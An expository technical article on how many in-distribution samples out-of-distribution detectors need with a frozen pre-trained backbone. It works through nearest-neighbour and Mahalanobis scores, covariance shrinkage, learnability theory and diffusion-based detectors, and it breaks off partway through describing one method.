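# Out-of-distribution detection with a frozen model: how many in-distribution samples are needed

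## The detection problem and what the number of samples counts

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine learning system is built for, which is called in-distribution (ID) data. Without such a check, a model will usually return an answer for any input. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives an example from eye medicine, where photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can accidentally enter a workflow built for fundus images, which show the back of the eye.

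Suppose a small clinic wants to catch such images but has no collection of them. It has 100 normal fundus photographs and nobody on staff who could train a neural network. It can download a general-purpose vision model, pre-trained on a very large number of ordinary photographs, and use it without changing its weights. A network used this way is called a frozen backbone. For each image, the backbone computes an embedding, which is a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Similar images tend to get embeddings that lie close together. The clinic runs its 100 photographs through the backbone once and stores the embeddings as its reference set.

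When a new image comes in, the detector computes its embedding, compares it with the reference set and produces a single number, the score S(x). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard benchmark for the field, write the last step as a simple rule: call the input OOD if S(x) is at or above a threshold, and ID otherwise. The clinic has to pick that threshold. (Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means "normal". Here a high score always means "abnormal".)

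The clinic also has to decide what belongs to the expected kind. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish semantic shift, where the content is new, from covariate shift, where familiar content looks different, as in a fundus photograph from another camera. Most OOD research tries to flag the first and tolerate the second, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that users may want to reject both in high-risk settings such as medical imaging. They also distinguish OOD detection, which is traditionally added to a classifier with several known classes, from anomaly detection, which treats all normal data as one group. Strictly speaking, the clinic is therefore doing anomaly detection, but both literatures use much the same scores, so evidence from either is relevant to the clinic.

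### Two scores and a toy example

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new embedding z to its k-th closest reference embedding, z₍ₖ₎:

rₖ(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) argued for using this score in OOD detection. They also scaled every embedding to length 1 before computing it.

The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored points with a summary of them. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, use a version that needs no class labels. From n reference embeddings zᵢ it takes one mean μ and one covariance matrix C, which records how widely the data spread in each direction:

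μ = (1/n) ∑ᵢ zᵢ

C = (1/n) ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ + λI

M(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

The small constant λ, added along the diagonal, keeps C invertible. Without it, C has no inverse when there are no more references than embedding dimensions, which will nearly always be true for the clinic. The older form, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), needs labels because it computes a separate mean for each class. It uses one covariance for all the classes and scores an input by its distance to the closest class mean.

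A small example has two-dimensional embeddings and a reference set of four points: (−4, 1), (−4, −1), (4, 1) and (4, −1). They form two clusters, perhaps left eyes and right eyes. The mean is (0, 0). The variance is 16 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the two directions are uncorrelated, so with λ = 0 the Mahalanobis score of a point (a, b) is a²/16 + b². We score five new inputs, two ID and three OOD, with k = 1 and no length scaling.

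| New input | True kind | Nearest-neighbour score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 0) | ID | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (5, 1) | ID | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| (6, 1) | OOD | 2.00 | 3.25 |
| (4, 3) | OOD | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| (0, 0) | OOD | 4.12 | 0.00 |

The points (6, 1) and (4, 3) are equally far from their nearest reference, but (4, 3) is offset in a direction where the references hardly vary, and only the Mahalanobis score reflects this. The point (0, 0) is in the empty gap between the clusters, and its nearest-neighbour score is the highest of the five. Its Mahalanobis score is the lowest possible because that score measures distance from a single mean, which here falls at (0, 0).

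Class labels would only partly fix this. With one mean per cluster, no mean lies in the gap, but two examples per class are too few to measure a spread. Both references in each cluster have the same horizontal position, so the estimated horizontal spread is zero and C has no inverse.

### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains it as the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting one half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The toy example has six pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The nearest-neighbour score orders all six correctly, for an AUROC of 1. The Mahalanobis score orders four correctly and gets both pairs that involve (0, 0) wrong, for an AUROC of 0.67.

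AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, but a detector in use has to apply a particular one. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The toy example has only two ID inputs, so the threshold must accept both. The nearest-neighbour detector then lets no OOD input through, while the Mahalanobis detector lets through one in three. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, which matters especially in a clinic where staff must check every alarm.

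Papers define FPR95 in two ways, depending on which class they treat as positive. Sun and colleagues and *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treat ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two figures are not comparable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

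The toy layout was designed to make a single mean perform badly, and real data are less one-sided. Sun and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour score with the class-based Mahalanobis score on one network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Average FPR95 was 29% for nearest neighbours and 38% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five OOD datasets, but two very bad results made its average worse. The better score for a domain seems to depend on the shape of its data, which is hard to determine from a small reference set.

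Difficulty also depends on what the OOD inputs are. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. For the clinic, a fundus photograph showing a disease absent from its 100 examples is near-OOD, and a chest X-ray is far-OOD. Papers define the two categories differently. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD data as differing from ID data only in meaning, and far-OOD data as also differing in visual style. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the distance between embeddings. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 (other classes of similar photographs) as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they found meaning too ambiguous to use and sorted the OOD datasets by how badly detectors did on them, so near-OOD is harder there by construction.

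### From one model per dataset to one model for many

The field in its present form goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, in which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a classifier on each ID dataset and used its highest class probability to judge whether an input was in-distribution. This probability was a poor measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But it still ranked inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes.

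Later scores used the classifier's embeddings instead of its output, but mostly kept the same arrangement. Lee et al. and Sun et al. both add their detectors without retraining the network, and surveys call such methods post-hoc. In both papers' main experiments, though, the network had already been trained on the full ID training set, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. A post-hoc detector can therefore be of no help to a clinic with 100 images. The clinic needs a backbone that is frozen with respect to the new domain, meaning that nobody trained it on that domain for the purpose.

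Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, showed early on that a frozen network could detect anomalies. They used a network trained on ImageNet to embed normal images from other datasets, then scored each new image by the average squared distance from its embedding to the nearest few stored ones. With one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as anomalies, average AUROC was 0.925, against 0.901 for the best competitor, which trained its own network on the normal images. Detection still worked well with only ten normal images. The method also beat a trained competitor on aerial photographs and on microscope images of white blood cells, neither of which looks much like ImageNet, though its AUROC on the blood cells was only 0.83.

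Larger pre-trained models have made this approach more attractive. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (Schulthess and Konukoglu, 2025) reports very competitive results on medical scans with DINOv2, a vision model trained on natural images. *Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reuses one image-generating diffusion model across several unrelated domains, with about 100 ID samples for each.

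### Four counts behind "few samples"

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort detectors built on large pre-trained models into zero-shot, few-shot and full-shot by how many examples they get. Papers use "few" for at least four different quantities, and a reader who mixes them up can misjudge the number of samples by a factor of a hundred or more.

The first is the number of reference samples stored. Li and colleagues store 80 to 150 images, depending on the dataset. A sample can also be a patch, because many detectors that look for local defects cut each image into small patches and store one embedding per patch. In *When More References Hurt* (2026), a study of steel surfaces, two clean images yield 12,800 reference embeddings. The 6,400 embeddings from each image share one piece of steel and one camera setting, so they are a poor substitute for 6,400 separate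 images.

The second is the candidate pool, the larger collection from which someone picked the references. Li and colleagues choose theirs by facility location, a method that searches for a subset that leaves every candidate close to some chosen point, but they don't report the size of the pool. If the clinic must gather several thousand scans to select the best 100, it needs several thousand samples.

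*HiMatch-AD* (Huo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares each medical scan with just four normal images. It picks the four most similar to each scan from a pool of 7,500 normal images for brain MRI, 1,542 for liver CT and 4,297 for retinal scans. On brain MRI, using the four most similar images instead of four random ones raised pixel-level AUROC (how well the score separates abnormal pixels from normal ones) from 0.855 to 0.989. The number of samples a hospital needs is therefore the size of the pool, not the four used for each scan.

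The third count is the number of labelled examples, or shots, per class. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports results for 1, 4 and 16 shots on ImageNet, and *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports them for 1 and 16. With 1,000 classes, 1 shot means 1,000 labelled images and 16 shots means 16,000, which is 160 times what the clinic has. The clinic has 100 examples of a single class, so it would count as a 100-shot case, even though it has only a tenth as many images as the 1-shot ImageNet case.

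Calibration samples are the fourth kind of sample, and the easiest to overlook. To accept 95% of normal images, the clinic must know what scores normal images get. The stored references are a poor basis for estimating this, because each one is at distance zero from itself. The obvious remedy is to hold some images back for calibration. But if the clinic stores 80 and calibrates on 20, only one calibration image lies above the 95% threshold, so a single odd photograph can move the threshold a long way. Li and colleagues avoid the split by computing the mean and spread of their scores on the reference set, which saves samples but may make normal data look less spread out than they are.

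Tuning can require additional data that these counts don't include. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images to choose a method's settings on CIFAR-10. The clinic has no OOD images, so it would have to use settings chosen on another domain, which may not work well on its own images.

### Training-free and lightly trained detectors

A detector with a frozen backbone can still involve training. A detector is training-free if it learns no parameters by gradient descent for the new domain. Storing embeddings, averaging them and estimating a covariance all qualify, since they only compute statistics from the ID samples. A lightly trained detector keeps the backbone frozen but trains a small add-on.

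Barkley and colleagues test a training-free Mahalanobis score and a trained detector, ReSCOPED, on the same frozen embeddings. ReSCOPED trains a diffusion model of about 8 million parameters on these embeddings, which takes two minutes on one graphics processor. Both detectors count as "without fine-tuning", and neither needs labels. Many few-shot methods for vision-language models (models trained on images paired with text) also involve light training, but they do need labels.

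The distinction matters when counting samples because an extra sample has a different effect in each case. For the nearest-neighbour score, it adds one more reference point for normal data. In a trained add-on, it also changes the parameters, which may serve another goal, such as telling the ID classes apart. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) trained models at 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 shots and found that accuracy on the ID classes rose steadily, while far-OOD detection went up and down and was best at 1 and 16 shots. Because these models were trained, the clinic cannot use the results to predict how much a 101st photograph would help a training-free detector.

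With the backbone fixed, the question of how many samples are enough has to be split into three. The first is how AUROC changes with the number of stored references, given the size of the pool they came from. The second, for methods that need labels, is how AUROC changes with the number of shots per class. The third is how much the actual false-alarm rate differs from the intended one when there are few calibration samples, which cannot affect AUROC because it involves no threshold.

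## What theory says about the number of samples

In theory, the number of ID samples needed depends most on how many independent directions the data vary in. No theorem gives the actual number for a frozen backbone on real images.

### Covering the normal region

A nearest-neighbour detector works well when every normal input has a reference close by, closer than OOD inputs come. Li and colleagues use this idea to explain why about 100 samples are enough for their detector. They add noise to an image at ten levels, let the diffusion model predict the noise at each level, and keep only two numbers. Path energy is the sum of the squared predictions. Dynamics energy is the sum of the squared changes from one level to the next. Each image thus becomes a point in a plane. Li and colleagues assume that the points lie within about 10 of the centre and ask for references about 1 apart. A square of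 side 20 then takes

(20 / 1)² = 400 points.

On a square grid with this spacing, no location is more than 0.71 from a reference.

The estimate is loose, and Li and colleagues settle on 100 because it worked in their experiments. Their figures suggest a better justification. CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of 1.82 in path energy and 0.94 in dynamics energy. A rectangle extending two standard deviations either side of the mean measures about 7.3 by 3.8, so it holds only about 27 cells of side 1. The same calculation gives about 13 cells for SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 41 for CelebA (faces). If the 27 cells were equally likely, 100 random images would land in about 98% of them.

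Random samples are less efficient than a grid because many land close together. Reaching 95% of 400 equally likely cells takes about 1,200 random samples. Careful selection reduces the number of stored references, but the candidate pool must still contain points in all those cells.

The picture changes quickly with more dimensions. Covering a cube of side L in d dimensions at spacing s takes n = (L/s)ᵈ points, so n points achieve a spacing of

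s = L · n^(−1/d).

The coverage error, meaning the distance from a normal input to its nearest reference, shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many points. The table uses a side of 20 throughout, and 768 is a common embedding length.

| Dimensions | Spacing with 100 points | Increase in points to halve the spacing | Points for spacing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 4 times | 400 |
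| 5 | 8.0 | 32 times | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 12.6 | 1,024 times | 10 trillion |
| 768 | 19.9 | about 10²³¹ times | about 10⁹⁹⁹ |

The number of references needed to cover the in-distribution data depends on the data's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary around a typical point. For example, a curve of length 20 can wind through all 768 dimensions of an embedding space and still need only about 20 references at spacing 1. If embeddings filled a 768-dimensional cube, nearest-neighbour detection would fail at any practical sample size. It works in practice, sometimes with as few as ten images, presumably because embeddings occupy a much thinner region.

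Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, estimate it from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to a point's k nearest neighbours:

local dimension = −[ (1/k) ∑ⱼ log(rⱼ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within radius r grows as rᵈ. Halving the radius therefore leaves a quarter of the neighbours when d = 2 and one in 1,024 when d = 10. The formula estimates d from how concentrated the neighbours are near the outer edge. A cruder measure, the effective rank, divides the total variance by the largest variance in any direction. The four-point example in the previous section has variances 16 and 1, so its effective rank is 17/16, or about 1.06, which means the reference set is nearly one-dimensional.

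The clinic can't reliably measure the local dimension of its data. Janiak and colleagues use 50 neighbours on ImageNet, but 50 is half of the clinic's photographs, so the estimate would not be local.

A low dimension isn't sufficient either. A backbone that mapped every image to the same point would be easy to cover but useless for detection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if their two numbers don't preserve the difference between ID and OOD, no number of samples will recover it. This seems to happen with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where their AUROC is 0.547. Janiak and colleagues likewise found that local dimension alone didn't explain how well Mahalanobis scores worked across backbones. Multiplying local dimension by how steeply the variances within classes fall from one direction to the next gave a better predictor, and lower products went with better detection.

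### A guarantee based on covering

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) base a proof on the covering idea in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They assume that no two ID points are more than R apart and that every OOD point is more than τ from every ID point. Their detector accepts an input if it lies within τ of a stored ID sample. Its only possible errors are false alarms, because no OOD input is that close to an ID sample.

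To bound these, they divide the space around the ID data into M small cubes whose diagonal is τ, where M < (2√d · R/τ)ᵈ. One sample in a cube is enough for the detector to accept the whole cube. Let a be the tolerable false-alarm rate. Cubes that each hold less than a/M of the ID data hold less than a in total, so the detector can afford to miss them. The chance that N random samples all miss a particular larger cube is at most exp(−aN/M). Adding this up over all M cubes shows that the detector meets its target with probability at least 1 − δ if

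N ≥ (M/a) · log(M/δ).

(The paper prints a where δ stands inside the logarithm, but its own bound leads to δ.)

With the dimensions from Li and colleagues' example (d = 2, R = 20, τ = 1) and both a and δ at 5%, M is 3,200 and N is about 700,000, thousands of times the number of samples their detector uses. N is this large because the proof must hold for every possible ID distribution, including one that spreads its last 5% thinly over thousands of cubes. Samples then have to land in cubes that each hold just 0.0016% of the data. This many samples always suffice, but real data may need far fewer. How N depends on dimension is more informative than its size, because M again grows exponentially with d.

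### Estimating a covariance from too few samples

The Mahalanobis score doesn't need a reference near every normal input, but it does need a covariance that the detector can invert. Janiak and colleagues write the score as a sum over the directions in which the data vary independently:

M(z) = ∑ᵢ aᵢ² / vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the input's offset from the mean along direction i, and vᵢ is the estimated variance in that direction. Directions with the smallest estimated variances get the largest weights, so errors in those estimates matter most.

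With few samples, many of the estimates are exactly zero. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) point out in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* that n samples give a covariance of rank at most n − 1. Subtracting the mean makes the n vectors sum to zero, so the first n − 1 determine the last. The clinic's 100 photographs can therefore vary in at most 99 directions. If its embeddings have 768 dimensions, the estimated spread is zero in at least 669 directions, although new normal photographs will vary in some of them.

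A pseudoinverse avoids dividing by zero by ignoring the 669 directions, so it doesn't penalize an OOD image that differs only in those directions. Adding a tiny constant λ to every variance also avoids dividing by zero, but it gives those directions a weight of 1/λ, which is so large that a new normal image gets a very high score for ordinary variation. Scoring the stored photographs reveals neither problem. With a pseudoinverse, all 100 get a score of exactly 99, however typical or odd they are, barring exact coincidences among the embeddings.

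More samples than dimensions make the covariance invertible, but the inverse is still biased. For Gaussian data with true covariance Σ, let S be the sample covariance computed with n − 1 in the denominator. A standard result for n > d + 2 is

E[S⁻¹] = (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) · Σ⁻¹

This happens because underestimating a variance raises its inverse more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Suppose the true variance is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The estimate is right on average, but its inverse is either 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 instead of 1. For d = 768, the estimated inverse covariance is too large on average by a factor of 770 at n = 771, about 4.3 at n = 1,000 and about 1.2 at n = 5,000.

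If every score is 4.3 times too high, the ranking doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. But a threshold taken from a textbook formula would be too low, because new normal inputs at n = 1,000 would average about 3,300 instead of the expected 768.

The uneven errors within any one sample are a more serious problem. Suppose the true variance is 1 in all 768 directions. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, the estimated variances at n = 1,000 will range from about 0.015 to 3.5. The detector then gives some directions about 230 times the weight of others by chance. At n = 5,000 the ratio is still about 5. These errors do change the ranking, because an input that happens to be offset in a direction with an underestimated variance looks far more abnormal than it is.

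### Shrinkage as a remedy

Shrinkage pulls all the estimated variances towards their average v̄. Talur and colleagues use the formula

C_shrunk = (1 − α) C + α v̄ I, with α between 0 and 1.

In the example with n = 1,000, setting α = 0.1 raises the smallest estimate from 0.015 to 0.11 and lowers the largest from 3.5 to 3.3. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest falls from 230 to 29. For the clinic, the 669 unseen directions each get a variance of αv̄ instead of zero. This reflects an assumption that an unseen direction varies by some moderate amount, not information from the data.

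The version of the Mahalanobis score in the previous section adds λI to the covariance, which is a form of shrinkage. Setting λ = αv̄/(1 − α) gives the same matrix as shrinkage with weight α, up to a constant factor, and hence the same AUROC. To choose α, and therefore λ, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage estimates the value that minimises the expected squared error between the shrunk covariance and the true one. It needs only the ID samples, so the clinic could use it without any OOD images.

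Talur and colleagues tested shrinkage on requests to chatbots and voice assistants, after showing that the covariance estimate was the main weakness of the few-shot detector. On a dataset with three kinds of request and five examples of each, a fixed α of 0.1 raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.95, and Ledoit–Wolf did equally well. Keeping only each coordinate's variance also gave 0.95, so the 15 examples evidently contained little usable information about correlations. On another dataset with 1,500 examples, about twice the number of embedding dimensions, shrinkage made no difference. Talur and colleagues had fine-tuned the language model on the few examples, so the backbone wasn't frozen, but the algebra of the covariance is the same.

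Shrinkage can hurt detection when the OOD signal lies in low-variance directions, because it raises the estimated variance there and so reduces their weight in the score. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score with only some of the directions and found one vision model whose best results came mainly from those with low variance. Ledoit–Wolf doesn't account for this because it is designed to estimate the covariance accurately, not to improve detection.

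### The Cramér–Rao argument for squared features

Li and colleagues also argue that squared quantities, such as their two energies, are the best features for detection from few samples. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. It runs as follows:

1. Treat a noise prediction e as d random numbers with mean 0 and variance θ, drawn from a Gaussian distribution and independent of each other. OOD inputs follow the same model with a larger θ, so detection becomes a matter of estimating θ.
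2. Differentiate the log-likelihood with respect to θ. The result is (‖e‖² − dθ) / (2θ²).
3. The average square of this derivative is the Fisher information, which measures how much one prediction reveals about θ. Because ‖e‖² has variance 2dθ², the information is d/(2θ²).
4. With n independent predictions, the Cramér–Rao bound is therefore 2θ²/(nd).
5. The average squared entry, (1/nd) ∑ᵢ ‖eᵢ‖², is an unbiased estimator of θ. Its variance is 2θ²/(nd), exactly the bound.

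The proof correctly shows that no unbiased estimator of the variance of zero-mean Gaussian noise is more precise than the average of the squared entries. The plain average of the entries has an expected value of zero whatever θ is.

The proof doesn't explain why 100 reference images should be enough. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, so under the model a single prediction determines θ to within about 2.6%, and one reference image would nearly be enough. Real images vary much more. CIFAR-10 images have an average path energy of 4.21 with a standard deviation of 1.82, which is 43% of the mean (assuming that Li and colleagues only rescaled the energies by a constant). The difficulty comes from these differences between normal images, which the model leaves out. The proof also supports only one of the two features, because if the predictions at different noise levels are independent,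 as the model assumes, the sum of squares contains all the information about θ and dynamics energy adds nothing.

Most importantly, the argument assumes that OOD inputs have a larger θ. Li and colleagues argue separately that a diffusion model makes larger and more erratic predictions on images unlike its training data, though they describe this as intuition and not a formal guarantee. Their one model was trained on CelebA faces, yet CelebA has the highest average path energy of the three ID datasets, at 5.62, compared with 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN. The detector can still work, because it measures distance from the references in any direction, but the variance model can't be the reason it works.

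The better evidence for squared features is experimental. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the ID sets, the two squared features gave an average AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.606 for first moments, 0.655 for third moments, and 0.874 for all six features together. This supports using squared features on these datasets, but how well they detect OOD images elsewhere depends on how far apart the energies of ID and OOD images are, which the Cramér–Rao bound doesn't address.

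### The guarantee for nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues prove a result about the nearest-neighbour score itself. If k of n references lie within distance rₖ of an embedding, the local density of ID data is approximately

p̂(z) = k / (c · n · rₖ(z)^(d−1))

where c is a constant. The exponent is d − 1 because embeddings scaled to length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A large distance means a low density, so a threshold on one is equivalent to a threshold on the other.

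To get from density to a decision, Sun and colleagues assume that OOD data is spread evenly over the region where ID density falls below some cutoff, and is absent everywhere else. They prove that thresholding rₖ then gives the same decisions as thresholding the estimated probability that an input is ID. With exact densities, this would be the best possible rule.

The equivalence holds at any sample size, but partly by construction, since the proof sets the cutoff at the value that makes the two rules agree. Sample size comes in through the quality of the density estimate. Sun and colleagues quote an error rate governed by two terms:

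(k/n)^(1/(d−1)) + √(1/k)

For their CIFAR-10 network, d is 512, n is 50,000 and k is 50. The first term is 0.987, and a hundred times as many images would only reduce it to 0.978. The rate leaves out constants, so these values aren't actual errors, but they show that the guarantee is very weak at this embedding length. As in the covering problem, more samples help more when the data vary in fewer directions. If they varied in only ten, an exponent of 1/10 would be more realistic, and the same increase would reduce the term from 0.50 to 0.32.

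The second term is a particular problem for the clinic. A larger k reduces it, but for a fixed n also raises k/n, which increases the first term. With 100 references, k = 25 reduces the second term to 0.2, but the "local" density is then an average over a quarter of the reference set.

The assumption about OOD data is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about what inputs might arrive. It suits far-OOD inputs such as chest X-rays better than near-OOD ones. A fundus photograph with an unfamiliar disease may well fall in a region where normal photographs are common, and the assumption rules out OOD inputs there.

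### When detection is learnable at all

All these results assume something about the OOD data, and some such assumption is unavoidable. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) derive a condition that any learnable OOD detection problem must satisfy, and prove that no algorithm can succeed in several settings. They also find that the conditions behind some of these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical cases.

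Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection can be impossible even when ID and OOD data never overlap. Suppose the ID data fill the interval from 0 to 1 except for a tiny gap, and the OOD data are a single point in the gap. No finite sample reveals where the gap is. A detector that accepts the whole interval misses the OOD point, and one that rejects enough of the interval to be safe also flags ID inputs. If a share π of test inputs is OOD, no method can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) on all such problems. For π = 10% this is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error from accepting every input.

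The stronger positive results show uniform learnability, which means that one sample size is enough for every problem in the class, so a user could know it in advance. The weaker ones show non-uniform learnability, where some finite number of samples is enough for each problem but no single number is enough for all of them.

| Assumption | Some finite number is enough | One number is enough for all problems |
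|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD don't overlap | No | No |
| ID and OOD are more than τ apart | Yes | Only if the ID region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and ID or OOD density changes smoothly | Yes | Only if the ID region has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| As above, and the ID data have a density | Yes | No, even if the region is bounded |

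The third row matters for near-OOD detection because it requires no gap between in-distribution and OOD data. If the OOD density is continuous and is zero at every normal point, it must be low near those points. Small balls around the samples will then contain few OOD inputs.

The region must be bounded because otherwise, for any sample size N, there is a problem on which a detector given N samples fails. One such problem has 3N widely separated spots, of which a random 2N are normal and the other N are OOD. The detector's samples cover at most N of the normal spots, and it cannot tell the remaining normal spots from the OOD ones.

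The clinic faces a milder form of this. If 1% of its normal photographs come from an unusual camera, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the detector may then flag every photograph from that camera. For a type that makes up 3% of normal photographs, the chance falls to 5%. These probabilities don't depend on the backbone or the embedding length, but a good backbone may place the unusual photographs close enough to the others that the detector still accepts them.

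The positive results also require the user to know certain constants in advance, such as the gap τ or how fast the density can change. The clinic has no OOD images from which to estimate τ. If it assumes too wide a gap, the detector loses its guarantee against accepting OOD inputs. It needs many more samples if the assumed gap is too narrow. In ten dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of cubes in the proof by 1,024.

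## One diffusion model tested across many domains

Theory gives no sample size for a frozen backbone on real images, so the evidence has to come from experiments. One line of work uses a single image-generating diffusion model, with its weights frozen, to detect OOD inputs in several unrelated domains. Li and colleagues report that their detector, UFCOD, achieves an average AUROC of 0.937 this way with only 80 to 150 reference images per domain. UFCOD builds on DiffPath, an earlier detector that used full training sets.

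### What a diffusion model predicts

Training a diffusion model starts with adding noise to images. If x₀ is a clean image and ε is random noise, with one standard normal number for each pixel value, then the noisy image at level t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

aₜ falls from close to 1 at the lowest noise level, where the image is nearly clean, to close to 0 at the highest, where almost only noise remains. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ and t. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time.

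The prediction has as many entries as the image, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Multiplying it by −1/√(1 − aₜ) gives an estimate of the gradient of the log-density of noisy training images, which points in the direction where that density increases fastest. The network returns a prediction for any image, including kinds absent from its training data. A detector has to reduce these thousands of numbers to a few useful ones.

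The likelihood of an image under the model is the most obvious summary to use, and it can fail badly. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, computed it with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as the OOD set, AUROC was 0.091. This means that the SVHN image had the higher likelihood in about 91% of pairs containing one image from each set. They then used a model trained on neither dataset, only on ImageNet. The overall size of its noise predictions gave an AUROC of 0.856, and the overall size of the changes in those predictions gave 0.965.

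### DiffPath

DiffPath uses both of these quantities. It moves a clean image towards pure noise in ten steps. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, and that prediction determines the next, slightly noisier image. DiffPath adds up the first, second and third powers of all the entries in these predictions, then does the same for the entries' rates of change, which gives six numbers per image.

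The odd powers preserve signs. A simpler version that keeps only the overall size of the changes could not distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their photographic negatives (AUROC 0.500). Using all six numbers raised the AUROC to 0.994. UFCOD's two energies are both sums of squares, so they may also fail to separate images from their negatives.

DiffPath then fits a Gaussian mixture to the six numbers from every image in the ID training set. The mixture represents their density as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, and DiffPath treats inputs in low-density regions as OOD. The training sets have 50,000 images for CIFAR-10, 73,000 for SVHN and 163,000 for CelebA. Heng and colleagues tried different numbers of clusters, including 50 and 100. With 50 clusters and a full covariance for each, the mixture has 1,399 free parameters, far too many to estimate from the clinic's 100 photographs.

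The theory behind DiffPath concerns the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For two kinds of data P and Q, Heng and colleagues show that

KL(P‖Q) = ½ ∫ w(t) · E‖e_P(x, t) − e_Q(x, t)‖² dt

where e_P and e_Q are the ideal noise predictors for P and Q, the average is over noisy samples of P, and w(t) is a positive weight. Very different kinds of data must therefore have different ideal noise predictors. This doesn't quite justify DiffPath, which applies one predictor to both kinds. Nor does it tell a user which kind will have the larger predictions, as Heng and colleagues point out. That is why they fit a density, which can flag unusually small values as well as large ones.

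The DiffPath evaluation covers 12 pairs of datasets. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each serve as the ID set, with the other two plus CIFAR-100 and Textures (photographs of surface patterns) as OOD sets. The choice of diffusion model made a large difference. Average AUROC was 0.931 with a model trained on CelebA, 0.853 with CIFAR-10, 0.850 with ImageNet and 0.838 with SVHN. A network with random weights scored 0.501.

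The model trained on CelebA faces outperforms the one trained on ImageNet, even though ImageNet is much more varied. Most of this advantage comes from the six dataset pairs, out of 12, that include CelebA, the model's own training data. On those six, the CelebA model averages 0.979 and the ImageNet model 0.844. On the other six, the averages are 0.883 and 0.857.

Heng and colleagues also found that careless resizing can make such benchmarks look too easy. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, so CIFAR-10 images must be enlarged, which blurs them, while CelebA images are shrunk and stay sharp. A detector can then separate the datasets by blur alone. Resized this way, CIFAR-10 against CelebA gave an AUROC of 0.999. When they first shrank the CelebA images to 32 by 32 and then enlarged both sets, the AUROC was 0.502. UFCOD works at 32 by 32 throughout, so it should avoid this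 problem.

### How UFCOD works

UFCOD also uses a diffusion model trained on CelebA, and also needs ten network evaluations per image. Its procedure is shorter:

1. Add one fixed sample of noise to the image at ten different strengths. Unlike DiffPath, UFCOD computes each noisy image directly from the clean one.
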